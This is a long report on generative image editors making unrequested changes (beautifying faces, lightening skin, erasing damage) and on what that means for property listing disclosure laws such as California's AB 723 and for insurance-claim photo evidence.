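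This table shows how the editors' medians differed for the prompt-only facelift edits. Identity is the similarity between the face before and after the edit, as measured by face-recognition software, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Editor | Change in the target (ΔE_tgt) | Localization ratio | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 | 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| GPT Image 2.6 Flare | 6.3 | 0.606 | 0.802 |
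| GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst | 6.8 | 0.617 | 0.811 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 3.8 | 0.537 | 0.872 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 5.0 | 0.604 | 0.835 |

FLUX 3 scored best on both preservation measures, but it mostly returned near-copies, as its target change of only 0.9 shows. On the nose request, it made the edit, with a target change of 7.3, and still left the protected area almost untouched. The near-copies were therefore specific to one request, and a buyer who tested the editor only on noses would have missed them.

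Ilyosbekov tried to prevent beautification through the prompt. In every request, he forbade beauty filters, skin smoothing, airbrushing and wrinkle removal, asked for natural skin texture, and told the editor to keep skin tone and lighting identical. The protected area changed anyway. He ran no edits without these instructions, so the test shows that they were insufficient, but not whether they helped.

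A slight tint over the whole forehead can produce the same average on the colour measure as the removal of its wrinkles. The finding that the editors beautified the faces therefore rests on Ilyosbekov's inspection of the pictures. He saw that the prompt-only edits had smoothed wrinkles on the forehead and around the eyes, but no surgeon or independent rater checked this. He also made the test inputs with GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst, one of the editors he was testing, and the results might differ for real photographs.

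### How the masked composite works

The composite needs no access to the model, since all the work happens after the edited picture comes back:

1. Software locates 478 landmarks on the original face, and a subset of them defines the target region.
2. A second set of landmarks, chosen because they should not move, shows how far the editor has shifted, rotated or rescaled the head. The software reverses that movement.
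3. The mask gets a wide, soft edge, placed away from busy texture such as sideburns, where a seam would show.
4. The software blends the pictures with the formula *out* = *x*(1 − *w*) + *ew*, where *x* is the original, *e* is the aligned edit and *w* is the mask's weight at that pixel.

The result is the original pixel where *w* is 0, the edited pixel where *w* is 1, and a mixture of the two at the soft edge. If the editor has narrowed the jaw, the old jawline can show through in this mixture as a faint second outline, as happened in one of the published examples.

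The method also depends on finding the right region. In early runs on faces in profile, the software misplaced the mask and pasted a translucent nose onto the cheek. Ilyosbekov then switched compositing off for faces turned too far to the side, so those pictures get no protection.

The composite's ratio of 0.989 confirms that the pasting worked but shows little about the editors, because copying the original pixels guarantees a ratio close to 1. The composite keeps everything the editor drew inside the mask, so a facelift preview may still show smoother skin along the jaw than the patient will ever have. Later methods that confine an edit within the model itself could also allow unrequested changes inside the region.

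For evidence, the approach suits requests with a clear boundary, such as covering a number plate or a bystander's face. The insurer would know that every pixel outside the mask came from the original file, provided the software recorded the mask and saved the result without lossy compression.

### A million edited faces

*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) covered far more pictures than Ilyosbekov's small test of current products, but used somewhat older models. It evaluated about a million pictures, using six models: Flux-Dev, Flux-Kontext-Pro, Nano Banana, Bagel-Edit, Qwen-Edit and SeedEdit 3.0. The test started from 1,066 photographs of celebrities and applied four requests in a row to each, such as a new hair colour, a hat, a moustache or a turn of the head.

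Their main contribution is a way to record which over-edits occurred. The researchers use an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to describe eight features of the picture before and after each edit: hair colour, hairstyle, hair type, beard, moustache, hat, glasses and head position. They then compare the two descriptions. If the request was for red hair and the man also gained stubble, they add one to the cell in the "red hair" row and "stubble" column. The full over-editing matrix has 35 rows and 35 columns, one for each category of edit.

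The models made about 25 over-edits for every 100 requests. Flux-Dev raised that average considerably, with 64 per 100 on one set of photographs and 68 on the other. Its developers had optimised it for generating images rather than editing them, and its results often looked like cartoons. The other five models made about 14 to 28 per 100, which better reflects what a user of an ordinary editor would have seen.

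Most of the frequent over-edits were not flattering. When asked for a bob cut, editors often also straightened the hair or turned it brown, and when asked for mutton-chop sideburns, they often added a handlebar moustache. Nair and colleagues attribute this to features that tend to occur together in training pictures. They tested only faces, but the same mechanism could affect objects, for example if sunny pictures of houses usually show tidy gardens.

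The matrix has no categories for skin, teeth or wrinkles, so it cannot record the kind of beautification that Ilyosbekov saw. This omission probably makes the figure of 25 unrequested changes per 100 too low. Errors in the AI model's descriptions, which agreed with those of human annotators only about 80% of the time, could make it too high. If the model called the same hair "brown" in one picture and "black" in the next, the matrix would show a change that never happened. The study does not show which effect is larger.

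The editors made more over-edits on older faces and on men's faces. For hair requests on one set of photographs, Flux-Kontext-Pro made 25.5 over-edits per 100 requests on men and 14.7 on women. In the second set, which also recorded skin tone, dark-skinned men usually had the most over-edits. Nano Banana made 32 per 100 hair requests on dark-skinned men and about 15 on dark-skinned women, the next highest group. For hats and glasses, it made more on dark-skinned women (50) than on dark-skinned men (33).

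These comparisons used far fewer people than photographs. The second set included 95 photographs of 16 dark-skinned men, and its older group had 41 photographs of 8 people. Some of the gap between men and women may also reflect the choice of features, since two of the eight are facial hair, which varies more among men. The gap between skin tones among men is harder to explain this way. It is the more convincing result because it recurred across all six models, though testing more people could still change its size.

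Faces also became less recognisable. For most of the models, similarity to other photographs of the same celebrity fell by 22% to 33% on average over the four edits, dropping further with each edit. Some of that loss comes from the requests themselves, since turning a head makes a face harder to match.

### Lighter skin and missing edits

*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examined changes in apparent race, gender and skin tone. The researchers chose 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. Three open models, FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, edited each portrait with each of 20 prompts, producing 5,040 pictures in total. Ten of the prompts described occupations, such as a senior executive or a cleaner, and ten described circumstances such as disability, old age or a need for free meals. None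 mentioned race, skin colour or gender.

The study defines two failures. In soft erasure, the editor returns a picture but omits the requested change or makes it only faintly. The researchers identify this by a score of 2 or less out of 5 for edit success, which includes near-copies and pictures in which the editor changed something else instead. In stereotype replacement, the editor makes an unrequested demographic change that fits a stereotype. The researchers flag any picture that scores 3 or more out of 5 for change of race or gender, so a flagged change is not necessarily stereotypical.

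According to scores from two AI judges, the three editors lightened skin in 62% to 71% of outputs. The rate was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black subjects, 54% for East Asian subjects and 44% for White subjects. Apparent race changed in 14% of edits of Indian subjects and 1% of edits of White subjects.

Human ratings support the difference between groups but suggest that the lightening was weaker. Thirty people rated 500 of the pictures, and each picture received three ratings. On the scale for skin tone, 3 means no change and higher numbers mean lighter skin. For FLUX.2-dev, the AI judges averaged 3.64 and the people 3.22, so the people saw only about a third as much lightening. The other two editors show a similar gap. The paper describes the two sets of scores as broadly similar, which is fair for the raw averages but much less so for their distance from "no change". The figure of 62% to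 71% therefore probably overstates what a person would notice.

Seo and colleagues also repeated the edits with FLUX.2-dev after adding a description of the subject's skin tone, facial structure, eyes, hair and other features to the start of the prompt. The score for change of race fell by 1.48 points for Black subjects and 1.23 for Indian subjects, but hardly changed for White subjects. The descriptions thus helped to preserve the person, but they also lowered the score for edit success by 0.43 points on average.

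The edits requested in this study are far larger than an evidentiary photograph would normally undergo. Turning someone into an executive leaves many details to the editor, including clothes, setting and lighting, and new lighting can itself make skin look lighter. The study's rates therefore can't be assumed to hold for requests to crop or brighten a portrait. They are still a reason to test such requests on photographs of people with different skin tones, particularly where skin colour is itself the evidence, as with a bruise.

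### AI models as judges of over-editing

People cannot inspect a million pictures, so most large tests rely on AI judges. Nair and colleagues give an example of how these judges can fail. An editor was asked to change a hairstyle and also changed the hair colour. The AI judge gave one score for carrying out the request and another for avoiding other changes, and the lower of the two became the final score. That score was 0.8 out of 1, so the judge must have given the picture at least 8 out of 10 for avoiding other changes, even though hair colour is much more noticeable than a scratch.

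*When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) tests variants of editing that use text-to-image generation in some of the denoising steps. On the photographs of GIE-Bench, every variant significantly lowered SSIM, a pixel measure, outside the target compared with ordinary editing. But when the variants applied this generation selectively, GPT-4.1, scoring unnecessary changes from 0 to 10, found no significant loss of preservation. A closer look at the pictures would be needed to tell whether GPT-4.1 missed real changes or SSIM reacted to harmless ones, such as slightly different grain.

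AI judges can also be too generous in scoring the requested edit. On the same 500 pictures, the AI judges used by Seo and colleagues gave Step1X-Edit an average of 3.90 out of 5 for edit success, while people gave it 2.97. A test that relies on such judges would undercount near-copies and soft erasures.

Nair and colleagues' method avoids part of the problem. An AI model describes each picture separately and a simple program compares the descriptions, so the model never has to spot the difference between two pictures. The method finds only differences in features listed in advance, and its results depend on the model that writes the descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with human annotators 79.65% of the time, GPT-4o 70.31% and CLIP only 35.47%. That low figure is another reason for caution about leakage and preservation scores that depend on CLIP.

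An insurer could use the same approach with a list of damage. A model would list the dents, scratches and rust in each picture, and a human examiner would review any pair with a missing entry. Nobody seems to have measured how many missing scratches this would catch.

### Damaged objects, rooms, wounds and documents

Most of the evidence concerns faces. No published test appears to measure how much of the damage disappears when an editor is asked for an unrelated change to a photograph of a damaged car, a shabby room or a wound. GIE-Bench includes vehicles and furniture, but its requests involve attributes such as colour, size and position, and it does not score defects separately. The idea that editors tidy rooms and repair cars without being asked therefore rests on theory, individual cases and analogy with faces.

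A few tests come close to measuring unrequested changes. *MDTD-ArtIR* (2026) tested editors on pictures of artworks with cracks and stains over the image. Qwen-Image-Edit tended to regenerate the whole picture, and when the damage was severe, the large editing models sometimes removed big parts of the work or turned it into a different picture. The editors were asked to repair the damage, so they were right to remove the cracks, but losing the painting underneath was an over-edit.

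*SABRE* (2026), which edits photographs to make test questions for models that interpret images, reports similar trouble with small objects in crowded scenes. Editing the full picture was often unreliable. The editor might fail to make the requested change, leave traces of the old object or alter unrelated things. The solution resembles Ilyosbekov's composite. A reviewer draws a box around the fault, the system repairs that patch, and a soft mask blends it back into the original. The paper reports this from practical experience and gives no rate of unrequested changes.

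Yi, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on documents. Their benchmark, *VDE Bench*, contains 3,506 requests to change text or tables on pages such as scientific articles and financial reports. They tested seven editors and used text-recognition software to compare the results with a reference version of each page, both in the edited region and over the full page. On the full page, the best editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, scored 0.90 for character similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, and Step1X-Edit scored 0.63.

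Most of the text on a typical page lay outside the requested edit, so a low full-page score suggests that the editor garbled words and figures that should have stayed the same. It isn't proof, because the software can misread a correct page and AI editors made many of the reference pages. Yi and colleagues had annotators check these pages and kept 3,506 of 6,499 candidates. One altered digit on a repair invoice could be a material change but would hardly affect the average.

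Testing whether editors preserve damage would require a different design from most of these tests. A request such as brightening applies to the whole image, so there is no off-target area to check for changes. Researchers could instead mark each scratch, stain or wound by hand on the original and measure its contrast with the surrounding surface before and after the edit. A tone curve would preserve most of that contrast, while an editor that repaints the surface would remove nearly all of it. The test would also need undamaged objects, to catch editors that add scratches, and several outputs for each request, since an editor may keep a scratch on one attempt and erase it on the next.

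## Audits and cases of altered property listings

People who browse or audit property listings usually see only the finished photograph, without the original to compare it with. In 2026 the property technology company Coraly estimated that about one in nine US listing photographs contained a digital alteration, most often a new sky. Evidence of edits that hide damage comes mainly from individual cases, and it is often unclear whether someone asked for the change or the software made it unprompted.

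### The Coraly audit

Coraly examined roughly 40,000 photographs that appeared on Zillow, Redfin, Realtor.com and Homes.com in the first three months of 2026. Delozier (2026) reports in *Most AI-altered listings go undisclosed, California law bans it* that 10.8% showed digital alterations. More than 90% of those had no visible disclosure on the image or in the caption, listing description or nearby text.

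Real Estate News' *How should MLSs, portals address AI-enhanced listing photos?* (2026) reports that sky replacement appeared in 69% of the altered photographs. Object removal and virtual staging (furnishing a room digitally) were also common. Alteration rates were 6.4% for living rooms, 5.9% for bedrooms and under 1% for kitchens and bathrooms. Among the four websites, Realtor.com had the lowest overall rate (8.7%) and Homes.com the highest (12.4%), though Coraly cautioned that the difference could simply reflect different kinds of listings.

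None of these categories covers digitally repaired damage, so the audit can't show how many alterations made a home look in better condition. The percentages imply about 4,300 altered photographs. About 3,000 of them had a new sky, and the other 1,300 or so, about 3% of the sample, had only other changes. But a photograph with a new sky could also have a digitally repaired roof, so more than 3% of the sample could hide damage.

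The sample was also poorly suited to finding such damage because it consisted of cover images and main gallery photos. About 90% of the altered photographs had changes to the outside of the home or its surroundings. Real Estate News also gives a figure of about 13% for exteriors, which fits the other numbers only if it means 13% of exterior photographs were altered. In that case, roughly three-quarters of the sample showed the outside of a home. A damp ceiling or a worn kitchen would appear in interior photos.

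Coraly's chief executive, Fouad Bekkar, describes the method in Online Marketplaces' *Real Estate Agents Are Among The Earliest AI Adopters In Any Industry* (2026). Software judged about 10,000 images from each website. Bekkar calls its detection "probabilistic" but gives no error rate. With samples that large, random sampling adds an uncertainty of only about 0.6 percentage points per website, but the detector's mistakes could matter much more. If it wrongly flagged 3% of unaltered photographs, those errors would make up about a quarter of the flagged photographs. They would also inflate the share of flagged photographs without disclosure, since an unaltered photograph has nothing to disclose.

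Bekkar acknowledges that Coraly has a commercial interest on both sides. It sells AI listing tools to agents, and it worked with San Diego's listing service on a system that flags altered images. A high estimate helps to sell the flagging system. This doesn't justify dismissing the audit, but an independent team should repeat it and publish an error rate.

The 10.8% figure also shouldn't be read as the share of photographs edited with generative AI. The photography company Open Homes points out in *Short Law. Big Questions. Zero Consensus* (2025) that most property photographers have offered sky replacement for over a decade. Much of what Coraly detected may be this older kind of retouching.

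A survey of buyers has different weaknesses, because buyers may blame editing for the effect of a wide-angle lens and may never notice a well-hidden crack. News on the Block's *One in five homebuyers have been "catfished" by misleading property listings* (2026) reports a survey of 906 recent UK buyers, commissioned by the company House Buyer Bureau. One in five said they had viewed a home whose photographs had been digitally enhanced to make it look better than it was, and more than half of them decided against the home after seeing it.

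### Documented cases

California's law on altered listing photographs grew out of a buyer's disappointing visit to a property. The listing showed a fully furnished kitchen with cabinets, countertops and an island with a breakfast bar. The buyers drove for hours and found none of these fixtures, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *AB 723* (2025). The Real Deal's *New California law bans undisclosed alterations to home listing photos* identifies the buyer as a former chief of staff to Gail Pellerin, the legislator who then wrote the bill, and says the real kitchen had only a range hood. Neither account mentions a disclosure in the listing. Someone probably asked the software to add the kitchen, since it would be unlikely to add an island if asked only to tidy or brighten a bare room.

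A rental listing in Detroit comes closer to accidental beautification. In 2025 the artist DeAnn Wiley compared the listing's picture with Google Street View, where the house looked much more worn. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2025* (2026) recounts her conclusion that landlords were using AI to stage their pictures and that the AI was "also cleaning up the walls, paint, windows." The difference would be consistent with an unrequested repair, but Wiley couldn't see the landlord's instructions, and the landlord may have asked for fresh paint. Street View images can also be years old. The committee's account doesn't mention whether the listing disclosed the editing.

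In November 2026, the first picture in a Zillow listing in Cheboygan, Michigan, showed a neat cottage with dormer windows, a flagstone path and a large deck. *Preposterous Real Estate Listing Uses AI to Turn Dilapidated Murder Cabin* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the later photographs, which showed a derelict cabin with drywall falling from the ceiling and a hole in the back the size of a double doorway. The cottage would not have fitted on the cabin's foundation. The listing, with an asking price of $80,800, said that some pictures were "conceptual" and did not represent completed work. The seller had therefore disclosed both the alteration and the damage, but the first picture alone would have badly misled a buyer.

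The clearest example of a change that nobody wanted is a bathroom photograph, also mentioned by Tangermann, that an agent posted by accident. It showed what looked like a demonic figure emerging from the mirror. Flattering over-edits are much harder to document because the agent has no reason to complain about them and the buyer rarely has the original.

However, people also order cosmetic repairs to photographs. Open Homes lists fixing driveway cracks, repairing blemishes in stucco or siding, and replacing grass among its free retouching options. A crack missing from a listing photo is therefore weak evidence that an AI editor removed it without being asked.

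### California's disclosure law

California's AB 723 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 723* (2025), applies to real estate brokers, salespeople and anyone acting on their behalf when they advertise property for sale. It does not apply to owners who sell their homes themselves. The Real Deal reports that the law also covers photography firms and multiple listing services, the shared databases that supply websites such as Zillow. The text mentions neither, although a photographer hired by an agent could count as acting on the agent's behalf.

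A "digitally altered image" is one in which someone has used editing software or AI to add, remove or change elements such as furniture, appliances, flooring, walls, paint colour and landscaping. The elements also include things beyond the property, such as utility poles, neighbouring buildings and the view through a window. The law does not distinguish between AI and older software.

The exemption covers images with only common edits, such as adjustments to lighting, sharpening, white balance, colour, angle, straightening, cropping or exposure, that "do not change the representation of the real property". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 723* (2025) shows that an earlier version exempted common edits that did not change the property's "condition". The final wording makes more sense, because an edit can change how a picture represents a house but not the condition of the house.

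California requires an agent who uses an altered image to put a reasonably conspicuous statement on or next to it, with a link or QR code to a public web page that clearly identifies the unaltered original. On a website that the agent controls, the original must appear in the posting or through such a link. The Cheboygan listing would probably not have met these requirements in California if its only disclosure was in the general description.

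AB 723 sets no fine of its own, but the state's Department of Real Estate can discipline an agent who violates it, including by revoking their licence. A wilful violation of the state's real estate law is also a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to six months in jail, according to the Assembly committee.

### A request to change only the lighting

Suppose an agent photographs a dim living room with a brown water stain on the ceiling. She asks a generative editor to improve only the lighting. The editor brightens the room but also removes the stain, and she publishes the photo without a disclosure because she requested only a lighting adjustment.

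She has probably broken the law. The exemption depends on how the image was adjusted, not on how she worded her request, and removing the stain changes how the picture represents the ceiling. She could argue that the definition covers only images altered "to add, remove, or change elements", which suggests a purpose she did not have. But the regulator appears to disagree. The California Department of Real Estate's *Artificial Intelligence in California Real Estate* (2026) warns that failing to review AI-generated images may result in violations "even if the alteration was unintentional". It also holds the agent and the supervising broker responsible for misleading advertising, not the company that made the tool. Her lack of intent would matter more to a criminal charge, which requires a wilful violation.

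If the editor had brightened the room and kept the stain, the picture would probably be exempt even though the software would still have regenerated every pixel, because the law concerns elements and representation. Smaller changes are harder to classify. An editor might slightly smooth rough plaster or change the grain of the floorboards, and the law lists both walls and flooring as elements.

Professionals disagree about what counts as an adjustment. Guidance from SFAR, the San Francisco realtors' association, requires disclosure when an edit makes a daytime photograph look like dusk, although an agent might call that a lighting change. Open Homes at first listed blue skies among its standard corrections but warned that they might require disclosure. It later paused sky replacements, as it explains in *California AB 723 and Digital Alteration Disclosures*, and now only corrects the existing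 sky.

The exemption is weakest when the agent doesn't notice the over-edit. She can discard the picture or disclose the change if she sees that the stain is gone, but if she misses it, the listing has no label and no link to the original, so the buyer can't check the original for the stain. A better rule for generative editors would require that link after every edit, whatever the agent requested. Conventional brightening could stay exempt because it cannot paint over a stain.

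### Rules elsewhere

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law extending California's approach to rentals, which is reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2025* (2026). Wisconsin has chosen a narrower approach in the Wisconsin Legislature's *2025 Assembly Bill 456* (2025).

| Law | Who must disclose | What requires disclosure | Access to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, sales (since January 2026) | Brokers, salespeople and anyone acting for them | Added, removed or changed elements, with an exemption for common adjustments | Required |
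| California, rentals (from January 2027) | Anyone who advertises a rental | The same, plus fully AI-generated images | Required if a camera took the original |
| Wisconsin (from January 2027) | Licensed agents | Changes to the property that create a false or misleading impression | Not required |

Wisconsin's test resembles one for material change. An agent there would not normally need to disclose a bluer sky but would need to disclose the missing ceiling stain. This avoids labels on trivial edits, but it relies on the judgement of an agent who wants to sell the house. The buyer also gets no original photograph to check that judgement against.

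Other US proposals are less advanced. Bisnow's *The New Challenge For Apartment Managers* (2026) reports a bill introduced in Washington, D.C., in October 2026 and proposals in New York and New Jersey. New York City's plan for rental listings, announced in July, is part of a package of 23 tenant protections that followed testimony from more than 2,400 renters, according to Fortune (2026). New York State has so far warned consumers about AI images and reminded agents that existing state law prohibits misleading advertising.

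In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits misleading commercial practices whatever tool an agent uses, but it does not specifically require agents to show the unedited photograph. *AI-enhanced property photos raise transparency concerns* (Loc, 2026) reports that UK agents have used AI to repaint walls and add lawns that do not exist.

Canadian provinces are considering different approaches. Beauchemin (2026) reports in *AI-modified home listings are everywhere. What buyers need to know* that brokers in Quebec want clearer definitions of the kinds of alteration. In November 2026, Manitoba announced a plan to ban AI images in property listings. A ban would be simple to explain, but it would also remove harmless uses, and an agent could still hide a crack with older software.

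### Virtual staging and graded labels

Virtual staging helps buyers imagine an empty room as a bedroom or study. Staging with real furniture costs an average of $500 to $600 per room, according to the Assembly committee, so virtual staging also lets sellers with little money present their homes much as wealthier sellers do. In a survey cited by Florida Realtors (2026), about half of agents said that buyers expect homes to look as if they had been staged for television.

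A buyer who knows that a sofa is virtual loses little, since the seller would normally take a real one away. The picture becomes misleading when the furniture covers damage or makes the room look larger, or when the edit also adds new floors and walls. An AI editor asked to add a sofa may also remove cracks from the wall behind it, and a buyer could not tell this from the label "virtually staged".

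The California Association of Realtors opposed AB 723 unless legislators amended it to cover only material changes, arguing that buyers already expect agents to show a home at its best. In the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 723* (2025), the association objects that decluttering a picture or correcting lens distortion would require disclosure. The objection about decluttering is reasonable, because decluttering can be harmless but would still require disclosure for removing elements from the image. The objection about lens correction is less convincing, because the bill exempts common adjustments that don't change how the property is represented.

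Nathalie Bégin of Quebec's brokers' association suggests sorting edits into categories, which is a better solution than exempting more of them. She told Beauchemin that removing a bag from a counter is not the same as adding a pool. Coraly's results support her suggestion. If every altered photograph had the same label, most labels would be for changes to the sky, and buyers might learn to ignore them.

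CRMLS, a California listing service, already has something close to a graded system, which usefully separates loose furniture from the property itself. Members may adjust brightness and colour without a label. They may add or remove furniture if they label the picture and place the original next to it. They may not change walls, flooring, cabinets or utility poles at all, or add AI-generated landscaping. A member who ignores a warning about an undisclosed alteration faces a $250 fine.

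However, grades would not solve the problem of accidental over-edits, because the agent with the stained ceiling would sincerely choose the mildest category. The original photograph is the stronger safeguard, since the buyer can use it to find changes the agent missed.

Many agents can't supply the original photographs. Some receive only retouched files from photographers who have deleted the originals, and others apply a filter on their phones before uploading. Jonas Bordo, who runs a rental website, told Bisnow that almost nobody in the industry keeps original photography. Kevin Donnelly, who directs an industry technology group, expects thousands of apartment communities in California to need new pictures and has heard estimates that these will cost thousands of dollars per property.

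These costs are a fair objection to applying the rule to old photographs at short notice, but a weaker one to applying it to new photographs. Keeping a second file costs very little, and Coraly already suggests that agents require originals in their contracts with photographers. A signed edit history could help show that this second file is the one the camera produced. The San Diego system Coraly helped build scans each upload for likely alterations, matches flagged pictures to their originals and creates a public page with both. But a digital repair that the scanner misses could still reach buyers without a label, so collecting the original of every photograph, flagged or not, would be safer.

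## Insurance claims: surveys and fraud figures

Insurers, like home buyers, often judge condition from photographs supplied by the person who stands to gain. They publish large figures for fraud, but none of the main ones counts manipulated photographs. The best-known survey of AI editing in claims measures what people say they would do and what insurers believe is happening. Neither the fraud figures nor the survey would reveal cases in which an editor mistakenly erases real damage from an honest claimant's photograph.

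### What people say they would do

Verisk is a US data company that sells anti-fraud services to insurers. Its *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026) reports two surveys from December 2025 and January 2026. One covered 1,000 US adults who own a smartphone, computer or tablet, and the other covered 300 insurance claims professionals at manager level or above.

Of the consumers, 36% said they were at least somewhat likely to strengthen a claim with a small edit that broke the insurer's rules. The share was 55% among Generation Z, 49% among millennials, 28% among Generation X and 12% among baby boomers. The study doesn't give the size of each age group, but the 43-point gap between Generation Z and baby boomers is too large to be chance in any reasonable split of 1,000 people. Some of the gap could still reflect how willing each generation is to admit to such edits, or how used they are to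 editing photos.

The study does not print its questionnaire, and Verisk describes this question in different ways. The study refers to a "small edit", while the press release, *AI Editing Tools Are Fueling a New Era of Insurance Fraud* (2026), says consumers "would consider digitally altering" a claim image or document. Someone who would brighten a dim photograph and someone who would add a fake dent could both have agreed. The 36% figure therefore measures willingness to make some kind of edit, and is a poor estimate of how many people would commit fraud.

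When asked about specific edits, 52% of consumers accepted adjusting brightness, clarity or contrast to make damage easier to see, and 41% accepted repairing a blurry photo for the same purpose. Far fewer accepted exaggerating damage (15%) or creating a picture of damage that never happened (13%). The study gives 39% for cropping out unrelated background, while the press release gives 49%, with no explanation for the difference.

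The 41% who accept repairing a blurry photo want the damage to be more visible, but a generative tool could fill the blurred patch with clean paint instead. The survey suggests that many honest people would be comfortable making a request that risks erasing their own evidence. It gives no figure for how many have made such a request in a real claim.

### What people believe is happening

The study also measured perceptions, and 62% of consumers believe that people use AI to manipulate claim documents often or very often. Verisk defined "very often" as more than half the time, and 29% chose that answer, though few of them could have known the actual rate. Forty-one percent said they knew someone who had used AI editing for financial gain, but that question also covered product returns and online sales, and several respondents may have been thinking of the same person.

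Claims professionals are better placed to judge, and 98% of them agreed that AI editing tools are fuelling a rise in digital media fraud. Nearly all (99%) had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documentation, but this figure doesn't show how often, since it would include a manager who had seen one doctored invoice as well as one who saw ten a day. Two-thirds believed that such fraud often goes undetected, which is plausible, but they can only be guessing.

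Verisk has an interest in making the problem look large. In its brochure *The Democratization of Fraud* (2026), it uses the survey to sell its image-checking product, Digital Media Forensics. Verisk emphasises that 57% of insurers do not feel very confident of detecting manipulated media at scale, but according to the study, 55% feel somewhat confident, so only about 2% are less confident than that. Verisk also asserts that every claim with a photo is now more likely to contain manipulation. The surveys cannot support this, because Verisk examined no claims for them.

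### What insurers detect

Aviva, a large British insurer, detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, an average of about £12,700 each (Aviva, 2026). It called this a record, but the total included Direct Line, which Aviva bought in July 2025. Aviva had never before reported the two companies together, so the purchase may partly explain the record.

Aviva's more detailed figures exclude Direct Line. The value of detected motor fraud rose by 39%, and home insurance fraud rose by 15%. These figures cover all methods, including inflated repair bills, injury claims and hire-car costs. Aviva's only statement about pictures is that it sees "a growing number" of claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance.

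Admiral, another British insurer, detected £86.8 million of fraud in 2025, up 71% from £50.9 million, according to autotrade.ie's *AI being used for fraudulent vehicle insurance claims*. Thomas's *Fake damage and imaginary watches* reports that Admiral partly blamed AI for the increase. The 71% is also easy to misread, because it covers all detected fraud and Admiral has not said how much of that involved edited images.

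Detected fraud can also rise when actual fraud does not. If an insurer receives £100 million of dishonest claims every year and raises its detection rate from 40% to 68%, the fraud it detects rises by 70%, from £40 million to £68 million.

Insurance Times reports that the Association of British Insurers put fraud across the UK market in 2024 at £1.16 billion, from 98,400 cases. Small exaggerations were the most common kind. Matt Gilham, a fraud consultant, told the magazine that the true frequency of fraudulent evidence is "still not consistently quantified".

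| Figure | What it measures | Does it isolate manipulated images? |
|---|---|---|
| 36% of US consumers (Verisk) | Willingness to make a small, rule-breaking edit | No, it also covers documents |
| 98% of claims professionals (Verisk) | Belief that AI editing is increasing digital media fraud | No, and it is not a count |
| 18,400 claims, £233 million (Aviva) | Suspected claims fraud detected in 2025 | No, it covers all methods |
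| £86.8 million (Admiral) | Claims fraud detected in 2025 | No, it covers all methods |
| 98,400 cases, £1.16 billion (UK insurers) | Claims fraud detected in 2024 | No, it covers all methods |

### Damage added to a photograph

Some claimants add or enlarge damage. Thomas describes several cases from Admiral's files, including a car with exaggerated damage to its rear and a gold and diamond watch that never existed. In another case, someone put a different number plate on a picture of a damaged Land Rover to claim for it twice. Auto Express reports that a van driver sent the insurer LV= a doctored picture of a damaged bumper and an invoice for more than £1,000. Investigators found the unedited picture on the driver's social media profile. Insurers can only publicise the attempts they catch, so these examples may be cruder than the ones that succeed.

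The facts of a well-known dispute over a rental flat are less certain than many accounts suggest. The Guardian's *Airbnb guest says images were altered in false £12,000 damage claim* (2025) reports that a London academic left a Manhattan apartment early and that the host then accused her of causing more than £12,000 of damage. His evidence included pictures of a cracked coffee table. Airbnb reviewed the photos and told her to pay £5,314. She appealed, offered a witness to the flat's condition, and pointed out that the damage to the table differed between two of the pictures.

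Five days after the newspaper asked about the case, Airbnb accepted her appeal. It eventually refunded her whole booking, about £4,269, and apologised. It also warned the host for violating its terms and told him it could not verify his images.

The guest believed that the host had manipulated the pictures or generated them with AI. Airbnb did not confirm this, the host did not respond to the newspaper, and the newspaper's report mentions no forensic examination. Which?'s *How your holiday rental could charge you £500 for damages* later stated as fact that the host had used AI. The differences the guest found are good grounds for rejecting the pictures as evidence, but they do not establish how the pictures were made. A generative tool could also produce two different cracks by redrawing a real one twice. The case is better evidence about Airbnb's review, which initially accepted photographs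 with a discrepancy that the guest could see.

### Damage erased from a photograph

The opposite error could harm an honest claimant. Suppose the claimant's car door has a dent as well as the scratch, and the editor keeps the dent but removes the scratch. An estimator working only from the picture would price only the dent, so the insurer would pay too little. If the scratch were the only damage, the insurer might refuse the claim. If the garage later sent its own photo showing the scratch, the insurer might suspect that somebody had scratched the door after the accident.

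No press report or published UK ombudsman decision appears to describe a claim that went wrong in this way. A court judgment might, though a dispute over a scratched door would rarely reach court. The two closest cases, neither involving AI, concern people whom insurers accused of fraud because of how they had handled a file.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's 2022 decision *DRN-3332271* concerned a couple's claim for a stolen laptop. The date metadata in two photos suggested they were taken after the supposed theft, and the insurer rejected the claim as fraudulent. The husband said he had taken the photos months earlier for a repair and only uploaded them on the later date. The ombudsman noted that dates can change when people download pictures from cloud storage, and called the metadata "a very narrow basis" for a finding of fraud. She did not decide whether the claim was genuine, but ordered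 the insurer to remove the fraud marker and pay £300.

The other decision, *DRN-5955441* from 2026, involves something closer to an innocent edit. A woman claiming for water damage copied her builder's quotes into a Word document because the original format looked wrong. The prices and the work stayed the same. Her insurer called the documents fraudulent and rejected part of her claim, apparently without contacting the builder. The ombudsman found this unfair, awarded her £500 and told the insurer to reconsider the claim.

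Fraud statistics would not include cases where editing erased damage from a photo, even if such cases were common. If an insurer paid too little because a scratch was missing, it would record the claim as settled. If it saw no damage at all, it would record the claim as declined. If it wrongly suspected the claimant, her claim might be counted as detected fraud. The couple with the laptop learned of their fraud marker only when a lender refused them a mortgage, and a claimant whose edited photo no longer shows a scratch may never learn why her payment was low.

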